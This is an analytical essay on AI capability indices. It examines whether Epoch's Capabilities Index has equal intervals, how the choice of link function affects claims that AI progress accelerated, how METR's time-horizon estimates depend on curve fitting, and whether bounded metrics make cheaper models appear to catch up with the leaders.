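A composite index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It links two benchmarks through the models tested on both, then estimates one number for each model from all its scores. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes such an index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and has used it to argue that the pace of AI progress nearly doubled in 2024. That claim makes sense only if equal differences in the index represent equal differences in ability.

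### How the index is estimated

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. With a steep slope, scores climb from near 0 to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. Truong and colleagues used the same formula for single questions, but Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks, because many benchmarks don't publish results for each question.

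Their data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch ran five of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions. The other scores come from outside sources, which often used different prompts or software for different models.

The fit starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares program then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. This takes a few seconds. The fit doesn't use models' release dates or training compute.

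The scores can't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty to 0 and the slope to 1 for WinoGrande, an old test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one original unit equals about 24 points. These choices don't affect the ratio of one gap on the scale to another.

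Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a newer, Bayesian version, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to November 2026. It uses the same logistic curve but estimates a range of plausible values for each model and assumes less random variation in scores near 0% and 100% than in scores near 50%.

### Two benchmarks linked by shared models

Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, and four models released a year apart. All the scores are invented.

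| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | not tested | 1 |
| Q | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| R | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| S | not tested | 88% | 4 |

If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, a model's capability equals the logit of its score on that benchmark. The capabilities are then 1 for P, 2 for Q and 3 for R.

Q and R were also tested on the hard benchmark, where their logits are −2 and 0. They differ by one unit of capability, so the slope is 2 logits per unit. R scored 50%, so the benchmark's difficulty equals R's capability, which is 3. Model S scored 88%, a logit of 2, which puts its capability one unit higher, at 4. The index therefore places P and S 3 units apart, even though they have no benchmark in common.

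The link depends on small differences near the top of the easy benchmark. If R had scored 97% there instead of 95%, its capability would be about 3.5. The slope of the hard benchmark would fall to about 1.4, and the estimate for S would rise from 4 to almost 5, even though S's score stayed the same. Real indices have many overlapping benchmarks, so one unusual score changes the estimates less.

### Where the unit comes from

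Taking the logit of both sides of the formula gives

logit of score = α × (*C* − *D*).

As with single questions, the difficulty cancels when we compare two models on the same benchmark. Equal steps in capability therefore produce equal steps in logits within each benchmark, but the number of logits per unit of capability, α, varies between benchmarks.

Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Going from an ECI of 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which are gains of 0.8 and 2.1 logits. The next 10 points would add the same number of logits on each benchmark, but only about 17 and 23 percentage points.

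Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear and says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. This claim to an interval scale depends on the logistic curve. With a different link function, the same scores would give a scale on which those two jumps were unequal.

Test theory's argument for logits also applies less well to averages over many questions, because the logit of such an average understates gains in ability by varying amounts. A benchmark's slope can correct for the typical understatement, but because it is a single number, it can't correct for the variation.

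### A straight line instead of an S-curve

Ho and colleagues give different reasons for using a sigmoid. They start from the idea that accuracy rises roughly linearly with capability until the benchmark becomes too easy, and they expect the transitions at both ends to be gradual. They also note that scores plotted against compute or time tend to form S-curves.

The literal version of their starting idea is a clipped line,

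score = α × (*C* − *D*), limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where *D* is now the capability at which scores begin to rise from zero. This formula fits the six invented scores perfectly, just as the sigmoid does. If the easy benchmark again has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, the capabilities of the four models are 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 1.02. The yearly gains are 0.15, 0.07 and 0.07. On the sigmoid's scale, progress was steady for three years. On the clipped line's scale, it fell by half after the first.

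The sigmoid and the clipped line make similar predictions for model P on the hard benchmark (2% and 0%) and for model S on the easy one (98% and 100%), so more testing would hardly help to choose between them.

The two scales give different ratios because the shared models were near the top of one benchmark and in the middle of the other. Going from Q to R adds 7 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 38 on the hard one, a ratio of more than 5, but the ratio in logits is only 2. If the shared models had instead scored 50% and 60% on the easy benchmark and 30% and 45% on the hard one, the ratio would have been 1.5 in percentage points and 1.6 in logits.

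The link function matters less for a composite index than for a single benchmark, as long as neighbouring benchmarks overlap in the middle of their ranges. The newest benchmarks often lack this overlap. Ho and colleagues note that few models do well on them, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and they think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

They compared the two formulas on the real data by repeatedly hiding a tenth of the scores and predicting them from the rest. The sigmoid explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped line 86.8%, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. AIC and BIC, apparently calculated from the fit to all the data, each favour the sigmoid by 18 points. A gap that large would usually be clear evidence, but both measures assume that the errors are independent, and a model that beats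 its prediction on one coding benchmark will probably beat it on others. The data therefore don't settle which formula is better.

This check compares how well the formulas predict scores, but the invented example shows that two formulas can predict scores equally well and still lead to different conclusions about whether progress slowed. Ho and colleagues don't report the pace of progress, or the date and size of any acceleration, under the clipped line. These would be easy to calculate, since the code is public and the fit takes seconds.

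### The pace of progress and the break of April 2024

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the sigmoid's scale from 2023 onwards (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit with 100 random selections of benchmarks, the estimate mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64, so it doesn't depend heavily on a few benchmarks. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42.

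They then fitted two straight segments to the trend and estimated the date where the segments met, which was April 2024. The pace rose from 0.352 units a year before that date to 0.689 after it, or 1.95 times the earlier pace. With the older data included, the later pace was about 1.7 times the earlier one, and the change came in mid-2024.

Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress never sped up, and the method still reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average. This false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period. If a real acceleration were as likely as not to begin with, and the method never missed one, an alarm would be correct only 72% of the time. In the real data, the increase fell just short of their threshold of 2, so it didn't trigger an alarm. The simulations varied the noise and the amount of data, but not the curve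 that links capability to scores, so the false-alarm rate doesn't include error from choosing the wrong link function.

Epoch later reported the same break in ECI points, as a rise from about 8 points a year to about 15. It then tested the acceleration more carefully. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers compared eight shapes of trend, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, by how well each predicted later models. They did this for four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on WeirdML, and the logarithm of the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. (A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.)

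Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines described those three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, though it covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

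This is much better evidence than the single break, because it tests predictions and uses several measures. The WeirdML result also shows that a logistic scale doesn't always create an acceleration. But all three composite indices use the logistic curve. The researchers varied the shape of the trend and how they selected models without changing the link function.

The latest published pace, from data of 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Epoch describes the advance since that date as linear, so on this scale progress sped up once and then held steady. In mid-September 2024, the fitted line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. The method that has to join its two segments can't represent this jump, which may be why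 it put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

### Which claims need equal intervals

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more capable than o3 | Order |
| Kimi K3 reached a level that the best model had passed about four months earlier | Order and release dates |
| The compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year | Order and training compute |
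| The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Equal intervals |
| Capability grows by a steady 0.55 units, or 14 points, a year | Equal intervals |
| Progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024 | Equal intervals |

The second claim is about a lag in time, which no monotone transform of the index can change. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to exceed that score, on 5 March. Measurement error matters more here than the choice of scale, because Kimi K3's 90% interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so the lag could be anywhere from under three months to seven.

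The third claim is also about horizontal distance, but Ho and colleagues estimated that distance from yearly gains in capability rather than measuring it directly. To convert the gains into savings in compute, they assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute and used the slope they measured in three families of Llama models. Their results ranged from no saving to a fiftyfold one. They also compared models within narrow bands of capability, which relies much less on the scale, and found that compute fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. They consider this second method less reliable because each band contains few models.

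On the fourth claim, the scale doesn't match many people's impressions. In the fit that includes older models, GPT-3 scores 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61, so the second jump is 1.6 times as large as the first, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that many people found it less impressive. They suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that the estimate for GPT-3 is poor because the model has so few scores. It's also possible that a unit near the bottom of the scale represents a larger gain in ability than a unit near the top.

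If so, the acceleration would shrink too. Stretching the part of the scale below the April 2024 level by a factor of 1.95 would turn the two segments into one straight line. But then, on a benchmark whose scores span that level, equal steps in capability would no longer correspond to equal steps in logits. The case for acceleration is therefore no stronger than the evidence that the logistic curve holds across such benchmarks.

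A capability forecast can be useful even if the scale lacks equal intervals, because anyone can convert it back into expected benchmark scores and compare those with the results. Ho and colleagues extended their line to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. When they made the same kind of forecast using data up to September 2024, it was slightly too low for the following year.

Even the order of the models depends on which benchmarks are included. Claude models tend to do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising where a photograph was taken. Adding more coding benchmarks, or splitting an existing one into two halves, would therefore move them up the ranking, although splitting a benchmark doubles its weight without adding information. The link function can also affect the order, because the index applies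 it before combining the scores.

### Support from compute and time horizons

The best argument for the scale is that it has simple relationships with quantities that were not used to fit it. Capability rises roughly linearly with time, with the logarithm of training compute and with the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted the time-horizon relationship to about 60% of the models METR had measured and checked it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The logit of the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

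Each unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so 0.55 units a year means a doubling roughly every four months. This conversion makes the scale easier to interpret. It also provides a partial check on whether the logistic curve created the acceleration, because the time horizon is measured in human working time. Epoch found that growth in the time horizon also sped up in October 2024, by 40%. That is less than half the ECI's speed-up, and the result depends on taking the logarithm of the time horizon.

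The relationship with compute is weaker evidence that the index's intervals are equal. In the three Llama families, each with only four models, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.41, 0.46 and 0.28 units. If equal steps were defined as equal multiples of compute, the size of a unit would differ between families, though differences in training could also explain these results. Kearns found that the main factor in benchmark scores is largely a proxy for model size. If so, an index of this kind would follow log compute even if its intervals were not equal in any other sense. His alternative model, which accounts for size separately, predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately.

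Two quantities can also be strongly correlated without having a straight-line relationship. If one grows steadily while the other starts growing twice as fast halfway through, a straight line still explains 97% of the variation between them. A figure of 85% therefore can't rule out a bend as large as the acceleration that Epoch wants to measure.

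## Time horizons, bounded scores and gaps between models

METR expresses a model's ability in human working time, which has meaning outside the test. But METR still has to fit a curve to turn passes and failures into minutes, so its results also depend on the choice of curve. The choice of unit affects whether cheaper models seem to be catching up with the leaders, because accuracy, unlike task length, has an upper limit.

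### From passes and failures to minutes

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It gives a model tasks that are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on many of the same tasks. It then fits the curve

chance of success = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)),

where σ is the logistic function, *t* is the time a person needs for the task and β is the steepness of the curve. The constant *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model is as likely to succeed as to fail. Apart from the separate slope for each model, this is the Rasch model with ln *h* as ability and ln *t* as difficulty. The main difference is that METR takes difficulty from human times instead of estimating it from the models' results.

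The time a task takes a human is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the log of that time. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This result illustrates the argument in Lewis (2026), *General capability*, that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same improvement.

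The horizon is not the length of time a model can work on its own, as METR (2026) stresses in a note on the measure's limitations. Nor does a model have an even chance of success on every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

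### The 99% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points give a β of 0.585, so halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. A probit curve can pass through the same two points, and the two curves give these horizons:

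| Success rate | Logistic curve | Probit curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 6.7 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.1 seconds | 2.9 seconds |

The two curves give nearly the same horizon at 90% success, but at 99% one horizon is almost four times the other. A Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon of about 2.5 seconds. If the model fails 2% of even the easiest tasks, it has no 99% horizon.

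None of these figures measures what Opus 4.5 can do reliably. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks and the choice of method.

### METR's correction and other possible changes

The figures for Opus 4.5 predate a correction. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the measure of how well each curve explained the results, which made the curves too shallow. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that this tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models, shorten those of weak ones, and shorten 80% horizons generally. Making the penalty negligible reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

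The note then tests how much other reasonable choices would matter, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | a little over 8 h |
| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
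| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, changing all the failures on short tasks to successes reduces the model's 50% horizon by a quarter, even though the change can only improve its record. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, and with no tasks over 30 hours, there is little data at the other end to constrain it. The same change almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. So a longer 50% horizon doesn't always mean better results.

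The shared-slope version deserves more weight than METR's standard one because it best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. It also makes horizons easier to compare, because the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of curve. The drop to 7 h 11 min comes almost entirely from leaving out five public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks. The adjustment for errors in task lengths is very uncertain, but the errors are large. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

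*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model, and all the estimates in the table lie within it.

Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a writer using the name ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is measured in log horizons, so if every human time is 2.3 times too long, every log horizon is too high by the same amount and the slope doesn't change. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for instance if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

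### Horizons beyond 16 hours

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people 8 hours or more. METR had measured human times for 5 of those, and the other 26 times were estimates.

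In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

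Success rates on everyday work are lower than METR's horizons would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Based on these estimates, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was roughly two hours in October, although Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February.

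The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from this kind of evidence that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. The difference in levels supports that conclusion. The essay also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than forecast. That is harder to judge over a few months, because changing the fitted curve in METR's tests could alter the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of two.

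### Why a bounded score closes the gap

Whether a developer with a modest budget can catch up also depends on the measure. Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading developer, which spends more on training every year, with one whose budget stays fixed. In their example, better hardware and algorithms multiply the effective compute that a given budget buys by 3.8 a year. The leader also triples its spending each year, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 11.4.

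Let *P*(*C*) be performance with effective compute *C*. Fogelson and colleagues require *P* to be differentiable and never to fall as compute rises. They call it a "meek" metric if

*P*(*b*^*t* *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* *C*₀) → 0 as *t* → ∞

for every starting amount *C*₀ and all growth factors *b* > *a* > 1. Otherwise it is "mighty". The names come from the idea that cheap, or meek, models might inherit the earth.

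Any metric *P* with an upper bound is meek. Let *M* be the least upper bound of *P*. Both developers' compute grows without limit, and *P* never falls as compute grows, so both scores approach *M* and the difference between them approaches zero.

For metrics without an upper bound, the dividing line is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithms of the two amounts of compute are *t* ln *b* + ln *C*₀ and *t* ln *a* + ln *C*₀, and their ratio approaches ln *b* / ln *a*. Taking logarithms again turns this ratio into a constant difference,

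ln(ln *b* / ln *a*),

which is 0.60 for growth factors of 11.4 and 3.8. So the two developers end up a fixed distance apart on an axis of log log compute, and the gap in performance closes only if the curve becomes flat along that axis. If the slope along the axis eventually only rises or only falls, an unbounded metric is meek exactly when

*P*(*C*) / ln ln *C* → 0.

The square root of ln ln *C* meets this condition, so a metric can grow without bound and still be meek. But few realistic metrics grow that slowly. Increasing compute a millionfold, from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOPs, adds only 0.25 to ln ln *C*. A metric that is linear in log compute is therefore mighty, and its gap widens without limit.

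### The same models on different measures

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the result with METR's data. They assume that the leader's 50% horizon doubles every seven months and is always five times its 80% horizon. The fixed-budget developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Both start level when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Their formulas give these results:

| | After 4 years | After 8 years | After 12 years |
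|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's 50% horizon | 11 hours | 1,300 hours | 154,000 hours |
| Fixed-budget 50% horizon | 1.3 hours | 18 hours | 250 hours |
| Leader's success on one-hour tasks | 89% | 99.8% | 99.997% |
| Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks | 56% | 92% | 99.1% |
| Gap in success rate (percentage points) | 33 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Fixed-budget failures ÷ leader's failures | 4 | 37 | 250 |
| Time lag | 1.8 years | 3.6 years | 5.4 years |

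The gap in success rate almost disappears, while the gap in horizons becomes very large. Similarly, the gap shrinks when measured in error rate but grows when measured in nines of reliability. From year 4 to year 12, the difference in error rate falls from 33 percentage points to 0.9, but the leader goes from failing a quarter as often as the other model to failing 1/250 as often, a lead of more than two nines.

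These descriptions suggest opposite policies. Suppose the fixed-budget developer is in a country that can't buy advanced chips. If we measure the gap by error rate, export controls only delay that developer, and any rules about what models may do will eventually have to apply to many developers. If we measure it in nines or time horizons, the controls give the leader a lasting advantage, and the main concern is that a few companies or governments will hold all the strongest models.

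The fixed-budget developer's lag behind the leader, measured in time, is the same on either scale. It grows every year, even as the developer's success rate converges with the leader's.

The table shouldn't be taken as a forecast, and Fogelson and colleagues describe their estimates as stylised. Tripling spending every year for 12 years would raise the cost of a training run from $100 million to $53 trillion. If the leader's spending stopped growing, the ratio of the two developers' compute would stay fixed, and a gap that depends on log compute would stop widening.

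Like the 99% horizon, the claim that nines are unbounded depends on the shape of the curve. With a probit curve through the same 50% and 80% horizons, the failure ratio after 12 years would be about 9 million instead of 250. But one of METR's alternative curves limits success to 99.5%, because even people sometimes fail trivial tasks. With that limit, the ratio would be only 2.7, and the number of nines would have an upper bound, making it a meek metric. In METR's tests, adding the limit made little difference to how well the curve predicted unseen tasks, so we can't tell from the existing data whether the lead in nines would last.

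### When users value different things

Fogelson and colleagues say the right metric reflects what users value. They give the example of two software engineers. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. The other wants the agent to complete the longest task it can at a reasonable error rate. The first will eventually find cheap and expensive models about equally good, while the second will keep wanting the leading model.

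This is sensible advice for either engineer, but it doesn't settle which metric a government should use when both engineers depend on the same models. And a metric that seems to describe users' values doesn't always match them.

Suppose a firm gives a model 10,000 one-hour tasks a year and loses $100 on each failure. In the example above, choosing the fixed-budget model over the leader would cost the firm about $74,000 a year in extra failures after 8 years and $8,600 after 12. The leader's advantage in nines grew over that period, but its value to the firm fell by almost 90%. If the firm's workload had also grown tenfold, the extra failures would cost $86,000 a year after 12 years, which is more than after 8. The firm's losses depend on the error rate multiplied by the number of tasks, and the classification covers only the error rate.

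The second engineer's preference might also have a limit. If none of her projects would take a person more than 2,000 hours, about a working year, the fixed-budget model's 50% horizon would exceed that after 15 years. Further increases would then matter little to her, except as a sign that the model is more reliable on the projects she has.

Users who compete with each other are harder to account for. Chess programs on cheap phones can beat any human player, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a stronger program, but someone entering a tournament against other programs still wants the strongest one. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't handle rewards based on rank, which depend on several developers' abilities at once. If a contract always goes to the best model, the leader can keep winning it even as its lead in score shrinks to almost nothing.

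People harmed by a model may also value different things than its users do. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of misbehaviour that becomes rarer but more damaging as models become more capable. If the rate halves every year while the average harm triples, the expected harm grows by half each year, even though a benchmark of how often models misbehave would show steady improvement.

If an ability becomes dangerous at a known level, a regulator can estimate when developers with modest budgets will reach that level, which avoids having to choose between these values. In the example, the fixed-budget developer reaches 90% success on one-hour tasks 3.4 years after the leader, and 99% success 5.3 years after. These lags still depend on the assumed growth rates and the curve.
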